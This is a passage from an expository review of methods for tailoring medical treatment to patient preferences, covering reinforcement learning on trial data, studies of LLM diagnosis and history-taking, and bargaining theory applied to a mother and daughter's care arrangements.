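With 600 patients, close to the size of the real trial, taking preferences into account improved on plain averaging by only 0.006 points. Knowing everyone's true weights would have improved on it by 0.019. With 4,800 patients, maximising satisfaction beat all the other methods, perhaps because a satisfaction rating already reflects what the patient cares about and a large sample averages out the noise in the ratings.

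The results for plain averaging are also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the simulation. On average, the second treatment in the simulation raises one outcome by as much as it lowers another, and it does not affect the third. The plain average should therefore be the same whatever the patient gets, and a policy that maximises it should gain nothing. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the table is a poor guide to how much the method would add in practice.

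Latent Utility Q-Learning did better in other simulations. One, based on a trial of antipsychotic drugs, had a single decision and two strongly conflicting outcomes. With 100 patients, the method tied with plain averaging. With 200, it gained 3.27 points on that simulation's scale, compared with 3.02 for plain averaging and 2.37 for Butler and colleagues' method. With 1,500, its lead over plain averaging grew to 0.57. In another simulation, with 600 patients, its lead over plain averaging rose from 0.019 points with two decisions to 0.046 with eight, as the program collected more answers from each patient.

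In most of these tests, the program used the same kind of preference model that had generated the patients. When the researchers gave it the wrong distribution of weights, going from 300 to 4,800 patients reduced the error in the estimated weights by only 7%, compared with 72% when the distribution was right. Even with the wrong distribution, the method still did slightly better than plain averaging.

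The simulations suggest that tailoring a sequence of decisions to individual values is feasible with a few hundred patients, but helps mainly when choosing a treatment involves a trade-off. If one treatment is better for both pain and function, Elena's weights don't affect the choice.

### Why other learning methods fit trials badly

Inverse reinforcement learning can't learn preferences from a SMART, because nobody chose the treatments. Preference-based reinforcement learning, which has worked well in games and robotics, asks people to compare two stretches of behaviour, such as two attempts by a robot to do a task, and learns a reward from their answers. Elena can't compare her six months of exercise with six months on duloxetine that she never had, but she can compare descriptions of outcomes, as BEST's questionnaire asks her to. Zitovsky and colleagues add that preference-based reinforcement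 learning fits one reward to a whole population, which would hide the differences between patients.

Hospital records contain doctors' treatment choices, and Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate from such choices a combined outcome that can vary from patient to patient. They infer the combination because patients find it hard to state without a good questionnaire, and a combination devised by experts may ignore differences between patients. Their approach makes sense if the doctors' decisions reflected their patients' priorities, but as with other medical records, they may have reflected the doctors' own.

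### Judging a policy from old records

Records are also tempting because they are large. But a new policy often recommends treatments that doctors seldom gave, so few patients can show how well it works. The usual remedy is to give extra weight to those who happened to follow it. If doctors gave the recommended treatment to one in five patients of a certain kind, each patient who got it stands for five:

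estimated value = average over all patients of (result ÷ probability of following the policy, or 0 if the patient didn't follow it)

When a policy makes a sequence of decisions, the probabilities of a patient's treatment matching it at each step multiply. The sedation policy that Yu, Liu and Zhao derived from intensive care records made a new decision every ten minutes and matched doctors' doses about 54% of the time. If each match were independent of the last, only about one patient in 1,600 would have received the policy's doses for two hours, and the researchers had 141 admissions to test it on. Doses tend to stay the same for a while, so the real share would be higher, but the estimate could still depend on a handful of patients with very large weights.

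A program can reduce this problem by also predicting outcomes for patients who didn't follow the policy. Zhong and Wang combine the weights with these predictions so that, in large samples, the estimate is right if either the treatment probabilities or the predictions are right. The researchers set the probabilities in BEST, but they would have to estimate them from hospital records. With such records, the method can still fail if doctors chose treatments based on something nobody recorded. If doctors never gave a treatment to a certain kind of patient, weighting can't estimate how it would have affected them.

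*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of reinforcement learning in intensive care, many of them based on old records. One study used 5,565 patients with sepsis to learn hourly targets for blood sugar. The program earned 100 points if a patient survived for 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died. The researchers estimated by simulation that the death rate would fall from 31% to 24.7% if doctors met the targets.

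No doctor had treated anyone according to that policy. The simulation assumed that a patient moved into the recommended range would do as well as similar patients who had already been in it. If those patients' blood sugar was easier to control because they were less ill, the simulation would overestimate how many lives the target saved. Liu, See and colleagues concluded that such systems still needed validation in real clinical settings.

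### Offering several acceptable treatments

If the data don't show which of two treatments is better, a program can offer both. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, describe set-valued policies, which return every treatment whose expected result is close to the best. The patient and doctor then choose among them based on factors left out of the program, such as side effects. If three treatments had expected survival of 80%, 79% and 60%, a program with a tolerance of two percentage points would offer the first two.

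The tolerance has to cover the whole course of treatment because losses compound. A patient who gives up 2% of the achievable result at each of ten decisions ends up with about 82% of it (0.98¹⁰). These policies are therefore scored as if people always pick the worst treatment offered.

*PiPrO* notes the limitation that patients can choose only among treatments that are nearly equal on the program's measure. If that measure is survival, a treatment that preserves Ruth's speech but shortens her life by six months will not be among her options, even if it is the one she would want.

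*Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (2012) applies the idea to outcomes that conflict, when researchers can't know a future patient's preferences as they collect the data. It compares set-valued rules with rules that maximise a fixed combination of outcomes, which do well if the combination matches the patient's preferences but can do badly otherwise. With Elena's two treatments, a program that gave pain a weight of 0.7 for everyone would always recommend treatment a. A patient whose true weight on pain was 0.2 would then get 0.28 instead of the 0.70 from treatment b.

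One way to avoid this is to keep every treatment that no other beats on both outcomes. Elena's doctor would show her both a and b, but not a third treatment that scored 0.25 for pain and 0.15 for function. But the list can be long when there are many outcomes, because one treatment rarely beats another on all of them. Planning ahead also becomes harder, because the value of today's treatment depends on which one Elena will pick from the next list.

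## Whether skill at prediction carries over to interaction

A doctor could hand much of this work to an LLM, which would ask Ruth about her symptoms and priorities, request tests and suggest a treatment. LLMs are already good at diagnosing from written records. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients* describes a study, published in *Science* in April 2026, in which a preview version of OpenAI's o1 outperformed practising physicians on real emergency cases. But hospital staff had already questioned and examined those patients and recorded their findings, whereas in a consultation the LLM would have to gather the information it needs by asking questions and requesting tests.

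Sceptics make two different claims about whether skill at prediction carries over to interaction. The strong claim is that systems trained to predict can't do interactive work that depends on people's values, such as advising or negotiating. If that is true, medicine needs a different kind of system. The weak claim is that good scores on complete cases don't show that these systems can do such work. If only the weak claim is true, medicine needs better tests and perhaps better training.

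Mathematics alone can't establish the strong claim, because some function from conversation to reply would conduct a consultation well. But training may not produce that function. Medical texts mostly present finished cases, so they give an LLM few examples of a doctor deciding what to ask. However, developers can also reward LLMs for how a whole conversation turns out, as Hartmann and colleagues did with 20 Questions.

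Comparisons between types of test support the weak claim. *MTDiag* (2026) cites a review of 39 medical benchmarks in which LLMs answered up to 90% of knowledge questions correctly but scored only about 45% on diagnostic tasks closer to practice.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help people decide what to do about a medical problem at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of three LLMs or whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

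Given the full scenario, the LLMs named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as theirs. LLM users chose the best response in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, while the LLMs alone chose it in 56.3%.

Some of the loss happened during the conversation. The table shows how often each LLM mentioned a relevant condition:

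| LLM | Given the full scenario | Talking with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The rest of the loss occurred when participants left the right suggestion out of their answers. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were relevant. Participants were hardly better at picking out the relevant ones, which made up 39% of the conditions they listed.

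Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also matter. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

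This trial is strong evidence for the weak claim. The researchers gave the LLMs exam questions on the same topics as the scenarios, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the LLMs' help. The researchers also had LLMs play the participants' roles. These simulated users did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Studies that use simulated patients may therefore miss some of the problems that real patients would have.

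The trial is weaker evidence for the strong claim. All three LLMs date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario they had read, so they may have forgotten details that someone in pain would mention. Some of the failures were users' mistakes. People with medical training seem to get more from an AI system. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with a live AI assistant and 65% without one.

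### Requesting the missing facts

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs can work out which facts they need. Its test, OncoRounds, has 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case has three rounds, covering the first appointment, the first week in hospital and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round, the LLM reads a short description and requests information one item at a time. It then gives a diagnosis, the alternatives it considered and a treatment plan.

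The best of the 32 LLMs, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. LLMs that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. But the LLMs requested much less in the last round:

| Average across LLMs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per case | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available information obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
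| Overall score | 58.0% | 55.1% | 51.2% |

Several LLMs requested only one or two items in the last round before answering, so they never received the genetic results that help determine treatment.

The researchers marked later rounds against a stricter standard, so the falling scores don't show that the LLMs' judgment got worse. In one case, LLMs recognised that a patient's bone marrow disorder had turned into acute myeloid leukaemia, but lost marks for not giving its full genetic classification. Completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% in the first round to 11.6% in the last. However, stricter marking doesn't explain why the LLMs requested less information, and a more precise diagnosis requires more of it.

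The LLMs were also weak at considering alternatives, averaging 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for the diagnosis itself. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports the same pattern in a separate study of LLMs at successive stages of a case. This could lead to poor questions, since an LLM that considers only one diagnosis has no reason to ask for the test that would distinguish it from another.

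A doctor reading an LLM's reasoning could easily miss that the LLM should have asked for other facts, because the reasoning can still make good sense of the facts it has. Braitsch and colleagues scored the written reasoning of 17 LLMs, and 91% of it passed a threshold that earlier researchers had proposed for high-quality clinical reasoning.

They come close to the strong claim by suggesting that the failure reflects a structural property of how LLMs handle incomplete information that arrives in stages. But they also suggest that training on complete cases may contribute, and the differences between LLMs make a fixed limit less likely. Newer LLMs did better overall. By the last round, Claude Opus 4.6 had corrected seven of its eight initially wrong diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B had corrected one of 14. The study gives no scores for doctors on the same cases, so we can't tell how 68.1% compares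 with what a specialist would achieve.

### The same cases with and without an interview

Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, measured how much LLMs lose when they have to ask for the facts. They turned 1,387 exam cases into standard records with up to 24 kinds of information. Each of 15 LLMs diagnosed the cases from the full records, then again by interviewing a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. All 15 did worse in the interviews, by 13 to 39 percentage points. Five of the results were:

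| LLM | Correct from the full record | Correct after an interview | Share of the record the LLM obtained by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72.0% | 41.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 66.1% | 27.1% | 27.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 30.0% |
| HuatuoGPT | 60.6% | 35.9% | 37.2% |

HuatuoGPT, a model trained for medicine, was the least accurate of these five with the full record but came second in the interviews. A hospital that chose among them by their scores on complete cases could therefore pick the wrong one. Obtaining more information did not guarantee accuracy either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obtained twice as much of the record as Kimi-K2.5 but was far less accurate.

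For most LLMs, at least 90% of the questions they asked were relevant, but many were not useful. Mohamed and colleagues examined 943 interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis. In 30% of them, the LLM never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it hedged or recommended general tests even when it had heard enough to decide. Longer interviews helped little, since accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns.

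How the patient spoke also affected accuracy. With the same medical facts, LLMs were 7 to 8 points less accurate for simulated patients with the least education than for those with the most. In one example, a patient with heart failure talked about eating too much salt, and the LLM suggested stomach complaints. When a more educated version of the patient described rapid weight gain and swelling, the LLM asked about breathlessness when lying down and diagnosed the patient correctly.

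Three resident physicians interviewed the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. They were right 48% of the time on average and took about seven turns, compared with 27% and twelve turns for five LLMs. This doesn't show how doctors compare with current LLMs, because the five included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Kimi-K2.5, the best interviewer in the main test. Mohamed and colleagues also rated difficulty by how long and how inconsistently LLMs reasoned about a case. If they used those ratings to choose the 60 cases, they chose cases that were hard for LLMs in particular. They report no scores for the residents on full records, so we don't know how much accuracy doctors lose when they have to ask for the information.

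Newer tests assess the interview more closely. *KlinikeBench* (2026), which covers 31 LLMs, gives credit for an essential topic only if the LLM asks about it, not if the patient volunteers it. *CLIMB* (2026) uses patients with several conditions at once, so an LLM that stops at the first diagnosis that fits will miss the others. Both use simulated patients. The rankings in *KlinikeBench* stayed fairly stable when a different LLM played the patient, but real people could still behave differently from all of these simulations.

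### A habit of answering early

An LLM might fail in a long conversation because it can't combine facts that arrive separately, or because it answers before it has heard them all. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, designed a test that helps distinguish these causes. They split 1,035 written cases into pieces and showed 11 LLMs one piece at a time. In one version, the LLM saw the diagnostic question at the start, with instructions to wait to answer until it had enough information. In the other, it saw the question only with the last piece.

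When the LLMs saw the question first, they gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns. On the largest set of cases, the results for three of them were:

| LLM | All facts at once | First answer, question shown first | Question shown last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 91.2% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 79.0% |

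GPT-5-mini lost 19 points by answering too soon but only half a point when it had to wait, so receiving the facts in pieces did little harm in itself. It could also correct an early answer after seeing the rest of the case, and its final answer was then right 94.8% of the time. Laboratory results were especially likely to trigger a premature answer, even though the LLMs had instructions to wait.

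These results count against the strong claim, because moving the question to the end wouldn't remove a limit on what LLMs can do. A clinic could use the same remedy by having the LLM take a full history before asking it for a diagnosis. But Fang and colleagues gave the LLMs every fact they needed, so the experiment tests when the LLMs answer, not whether they can work out what to ask.

### A panel of five imaginary doctors

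The best evidence that LLMs can choose their own questions comes from Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025), which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test called SDBench. An LLM or a doctor starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second LLM has the case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the file lacks a test result, this LLM makes up a realistic one, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. The benchmark also adds up the cost of the tests and visits.

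They built a system for this task, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator or MAI-DxO, in which one LLM plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for contrary evidence and for tests that could prove the favourite wrong.
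- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper alternatives and rejects expensive tests that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

Choosing a good question for a patient involves a similar division of labour. One calculation estimates how much information the question would provide, and the other assesses whether that information justifies the burden of getting it.

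| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, economical version | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

OpenAI's o3 did well even without the panel, when given a short prompt to ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis when ready. In the economical version, the panel helped mainly by avoiding wasteful tests. The panel improved accuracy more for other LLMs, by an average of 11 points.

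*Science* published updated results in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases, while physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying LLMs.

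The physicians in the comparison were generalists working alone on cases they would normally refer to specialists, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The case files are also easier to question than patients, who may not use clinical language and may forget a symptom or talk about salt when the problem is swelling. SDBench therefore leaves out much of what went wrong in Bean and colleagues' trial. It also counts a diagnosis as correct if treatment would stay largely the same, while OncoRounds requires the exact subtype, which may explain part of the difference in scores.

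Even so, SDBench contradicts the part of the strong claim about gathering evidence. A defender could reply that o3 isn't purely a predictor, because OpenAI also trained it by reinforcement learning. But then the strong claim wouldn't apply to many of the LLMs that doctors and patients now use, because they have had such training too.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, with 100 real patients who had urgent appointments at a primary care clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit. AMIE runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro without further medical training. Throughout the conversation, it keeps a record of the patient's story, the possible diagnoses and the information still missing, and bases its questions on that record.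 Before offering any diagnosis, it summarises what it has understood and asks the patient to correct it. This step could catch some of the misunderstandings that Bean and colleagues saw.

A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that the supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Independent clinicians, who didn't know which plans came from AMIE, rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly overall as the doctors', but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

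The study had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without first using AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. The 90% may also be too high. Brodeur and colleagues took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later, but the patient's doctor had received AMIE's list before the appointment and may have been influenced by it. The study also excluded emergencies, mental health problems, pregnant patients, people whose first language wasn't English, and people without a computer or another device larger than a phone. These rules probably left out some of the people who would have the most trouble talking to a chatbot.

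Within those limits, the study shows that a system built on a general-purpose LLM can take a useful medical history from real people. Together with SDBench, it makes the strong claim hard to defend for diagnosis. Developers have released better LLMs since both studies, but the weak claim applies to those too, because a hospital would still have to test them with its own patients.

Neither study tested the part of the strong claim about values. Whether a diagnosis is correct doesn't depend on what the patient wants, and AMIE's patients never saw its treatment plans.

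### When patients say what they want

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how LLMs respond when a patient states a preference. The experiment used two short cases, one about a patient having chemotherapy and one about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu presented each case either without a preference or with one of 12 statements, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life. The statements covered both ends of six scales, including tolerance for risk and concern about cost. Four LLMs recommended a treatment each time and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

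The study measures an LLM's sensitivity to a statement as

|rating with the statement − rating without it| / 4

where 4 is the largest possible change. The LLMs reported taking the patient's values into account every time, but the average changes were modest:

| LLM | Rating with no stated preference | Average sensitivity | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
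| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |

A sensitivity of 0.13 corresponds to about half a point on the five-point scale, and 0.27 to about one point. The LLMs differed by more than that even without a stated preference, with GPT-5.2's ratings 1.5 points higher than those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. If the ratings are comparable across LLMs, a hospital's choice of LLM could affect the advice more than the patient's stated preferences do.

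However, a small change in the recommendation isn't always a failure. Ruth's treatment threshold is 25%, so if her risk of disease were 60%, a moderate change in her values shouldn't alter the recommendation. The formula also makes some LLMs look less responsive than they are. An LLM whose initial rating is 2 can become only one point more cautious, so its sensitivity can't exceed 0.25 for a patient who wants less treatment. The direction of change is easier to interpret, since a request for gentler treatment should never lead to a more aggressive recommendation.

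Basu then tried six variations of the prompt with GPT-5.2 on the heart case. Telling the model to list the patient's values before reasoning reduced its sensitivity slightly. Telling it to score each treatment on several criteria, much as a decision analyst would, raised the share of changes in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%. Asking it to disclose its own default values had the same effect. None of the differences was statistically significant.

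The experiment is a pilot, with only two cases and one answer per condition. The LLMs also rated their own recommendations, and no clinician checked whether the treatments had changed as much as the ratings. The results are some evidence against the strong claim because they show that stated values can influence an LLM's advice, but they don't show that the amount of influence is right.

To find that out, researchers would need cases in which they know when the recommendation should change. Ruth's choice between treatments A and B is one, since it depends on whether her weight on survival is above 0.625. An LLM that understood her values should switch its recommendation at about that point and nowhere else. Researchers could run the test first with written statements of her priorities and then with real patients, who might need several questions to work out their own.

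## Negotiating when the parties want different things

Even an LLM that followed Ruth's priorities perfectly could recommend a plan that fails, because other people have to agree to it. Suppose that after her treatment Ruth needs someone with her day and night. Her daughter Clara is willing to help, but they disagree about two things. Ruth wants to stay in her own home, but Clara wants her to move in with Clara's family. Ruth also wants Clara herself to help at night, but Clara wants to hire a carer. A program that maximised Ruth's utility would decide both issues in Ruth's favour, and Clara might then refuse to help at all.

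### Trading across issues

Bargaining theory starts with what each person gets if the talks fail. If Ruth and Clara can't agree, Ruth will go to a nursing home. Each woman's utility for that outcome is her reservation value, and she won't accept an agreement that is worth less to her. In a sale, the reservation values are the lowest price the seller will take and the highest price the buyer will pay. Any price between these leaves both people better off than no sale.

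Ruth and Clara each score agreements from 0 to 10, where 10 means getting her way on both issues and 0 means losing on both, which each considers no better than the nursing home. Ruth puts 80% of her weight on where she lives, and Clara puts 80% of hers on who covers the nights. They could split each issue, with Ruth spending every other week at Clara's and Clara covering half the nights. Or they could trade, with Ruth staying in her own home while a carer covers every night.

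| Agreement | Ruth | Clara | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split each issue | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Trade across issues | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Ruth gets her way on both | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The trade is a joint gain, because both women prefer it to the even split. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement with the largest product of the two people's gains over their reservation values:

(Ruth's utility − her reservation value) × (Clara's utility − her reservation value)

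Both reservation values are 0 here, and no other agreement has a product above 64. Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- It never picks an agreement if another is better for one person and no worse for the other.
- It treats two people in identical positions alike.
- Changing the unit or zero point of either person's utility scale doesn't affect the choice.
- Removing agreements that the rule would not have picked doesn't affect it either.

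The rule favours whoever would lose less if the talks failed. Suppose Clara has found a nursing home she likes, which raises her reservation value to 7, while Ruth's stays at 0. The trade now has a product of 8 × 1 = 8. If Ruth instead spends a quarter of her time at Clara's, with a carer still covering the nights, Ruth gets 6 and Clara 8.5, for a product of 6 × 1.5 = 9. The rule therefore selects this arrangement, and Ruth loses two points although neither woman has changed her mind about the care itself. Such talks may tend to go this way, but it is a troubling way to decide for sick people, who often have the worst alternatives.

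### Reasons to misstate priorities

Somebody has to know both Ruth's and Clara's priorities to find the trade. If they only say what they want on each issue, they seem to disagree about everything, and splitting each issue looks fair. A mediator could compute the better agreement by asking both how much each issue matters to them, but each would then have a reason to lie.

Suppose Ruth answers honestly, while Clara claims to put 60% of her weight on where Ruth lives. The product is now largest, on the reported weights, if Ruth spends a sixth of her time at Clara's and a carer covers every night. Clara's true utility rises from 8 to 8.3, and Ruth's falls from 8 to 6.7. But if Ruth lies too, and claims to put 60% of her weight on the nights, the mediator favours each of them on the issue she cares less about. Ruth moves in with Clara, Clara gets up every night, and each ends up with a true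 utility of 2.

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem has no general solution, even for a simple sale. If buyer and seller keep their valuations private, and either might value the item more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. A mother and daughter may do better than strangers because they know a lot about each other and have to live with the result.

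### Bargaining and averaging

Another way to combine two people's utilities is to average them, as the heart-transplant researchers did with their participants' weights. Averaging can rank plans differently from multiplying. Suppose plan X is worth 9 to Ruth and 2 to Clara, and plan Y is worth 5 to each. X has the higher average (5.5 against 5), but Y has the higher product (25 against 18). If we recorded Ruth's utilities on a scale half as long, the averages would become 3.25 for X and 3.75 for Y, so Y would have the higher average too. The order of the products wouldn't change, because both would be halved. Averaging also doesn't account for reservation values. If Clara's were 3, she would refuse X.

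Averaging makes more sense when one authority has to decide for everybody. For example, patients waiting for a heart can't bargain, and few people would want better terms to go to the patient with the best alternative. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group and each of its members follow expected utility theory, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so someone still has to decide how much each person's utility counts.

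Nash's rule, by contrast, can't be rewritten as one utility function for the group. Suppose there are only two options: Ruth gets her way on everything, which is worth 10 to her and 0 to Clara, or Clara gets hers, which is worth 10 to Clara and 0 to Ruth. The product of their utilities is zero either way. Tossing a coin between the options gives each woman an expected utility of 5, for a product of 25, so the rule ranks the toss above both options. Someone who maximises expected utility would never rank them that way, because an average of two numbers can't be higher than both. The toss is still a sensible choice for Ruth and Clara, since it gives each a fair chance. A program that helps people who can each refuse a deal therefore has to keep their utilities and reservation values separate.

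### Doctor and patient as negotiators

Economists have used bargaining theory to describe conflicts between patients and providers. McGuire and Ellis (1990) modelled how much treatment a patient gets when insurance and the way providers are paid lead the two sides to want different amounts. De Jaegher (2012), in *The Value of Private Patient Information in the Physician-Patient Relationship*, considers a physician who always wants the patient to have a particular treatment, and a patient with only imperfect clues about whether she needs it. More informative clues can leave her better or worse off. Both works describe the outcomes of these conflicts without claiming that they are right.

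Some computer scientists go further and want programs to do the bargaining. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Fuzzy constraint-based agent negotiation framework for doctor-patient shared decision-making*, built one agent for the doctor and one for the patient. Each agent measures its satisfaction with an offer as a weighted sum over the issues. It starts by demanding full satisfaction, then lowers its demand each round according to how far the other side has moved, how satisfied it is and how much time remains. The main example is an eight-year-old with severe asthma, with preferences that the researchers took from questionnaires:

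| Issue | Doctor's preferred range (weight) | Patient's preferred range (weight) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, thousand yuan | 4–8 (0.15) | 1–3.5 (0.30) | 3.79 |
| Effectiveness, 1–10 | 7–8 (0.30) | 9–10 (0.25) | 9 |
| Side effects | 10–15% (0.25) | 0–5% (0.20) | 7% |
| Risk | 10–15% (0.20) | 0–5% (0.15) | 7% |
| Convenience, 1–10 | 7–8 (0.10) | 9–10 (0.10) | 9 |

The agents agreed in the seventh round, with a satisfaction of 0.53 for the doctor and 0.77 for the patient. A second program then ranked five real treatments by how closely they matched the agreement.

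The doctor's ranges in the table are more likely to be estimates of what treatment can achieve than preferences, because as preferences they would mean that the doctor dislikes treatments that are too safe or too effective. Bargaining can't make a drug safer. If the doctor expects side effects in 10% of children and the family hopes for none, they need evidence, and a compromise of 7% may not match any drug. The two might really want different things only on cost, and it is hard to see why a doctor's wish for a more expensive treatment should increase what the family pays.

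The researchers also ran larger tests with up to nine issues, but they gave every issue the same weight. That removed the differences in priority that made Ruth and Clara's trade possible.

Later models keep the two agents and improve how they negotiate. *An opponent model for agent-based shared decision-making via a genetic algorithm* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2023) adds a program that estimates the other side's preferences from its offers, because doctors and patients often don't disclose them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Automated Negotiation Model for Shared Decision-Making* (Wen, Cai and colleagues) uses reinforcement learning to adapt the agents' strategies.

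### Whether the doctor's preferences should count

The 2023 model assumes that shared decision-making fairly combines the treatment preferences of doctors and patients. Supporters of shared decision-making want both to take part and agree on a plan, but that doesn't mean the utility function should include both sets of preferences. Clara's wishes count because she, not her doctor, will live with the outcome.

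A doctor may recommend surgery because she predicts it will work better. That prediction belongs in the probabilities, and adding it to the utilities as a preference would count it twice. She might also favour surgery because her clinic earns more from it, which is not a reason for the patient to have it.

A doctor's duties and limits work better as restrictions on the options than as weights in a joint utility function. She shouldn't prescribe antibiotics for a virus, however much the patient wants them, but if her refusal were only a weight, a strong enough wish could outweigh it. Similarly, a surgeon who thinks an operation is too dangerous can decline to perform it and refer the patient to someone else. In bargaining terms, she has the right to walk away, but no say in which of the acceptable treatments the patient picks.

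The therapy-planning model in *Semantic and pragmatic precision in conversational AI systems* balances the patient's best interest, as the doctor sees it, against the patient's autonomy. This is easier to defend than bargaining over the doctor's own tastes, but if best interest can outweigh autonomy, the doctor can to some extent overrule a patient who understands the choice.

### One weight for two groups

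*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* starts from a difference between patients and healthcare providers. In a choice experiment on cholesterol-lowering drugs, both groups weighed six features. Patients cared most about avoiding liver damage, then about how and how often they would take the drug, the two features providers ranked lowest. A model trained on both groups' combined answers would hide this disagreement.

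The proposed remedy is a weight, α, which sets how far a prediction follows the community's view and how far the physicians':

combined score = α × (community score) + (1 − α) × (physician score)

The researchers generated 10,000 scenarios without involving any patients or physicians. Each had a true outcome, such as whether a patient takes her medication. An LLM then wrote a community description and a physician description of each scenario. Simulated community feedback covered every case but contained random errors. Simulated physician feedback covered only some cases and was biased towards predicting that patients would take their medication. The program learned α by trial and error, based on how well its predictions matched the feedback.

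α moved towards the physicians as the community's errors increased, and towards the community as the physicians' bias increased. When both sources were poor, it stayed near one half. The program learned which source to trust about a fact. But when Ruth and Clara disagree about the nights, neither is misreporting a true answer, so a mediator can't use a measure of reliability to decide whose wishes should count for more.

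The learned weight wasn't ideal for prediction either. In all four conditions the researchers checked, predictions were most accurate when α was roughly 0.4 to 0.6, but when only one source was poor, the program set α close to 0 or 1. It also applies the same α to every case, so it can't give patients more say about how often they take a drug and physicians more say about its dangers.

### LLMs that know what the other side wants

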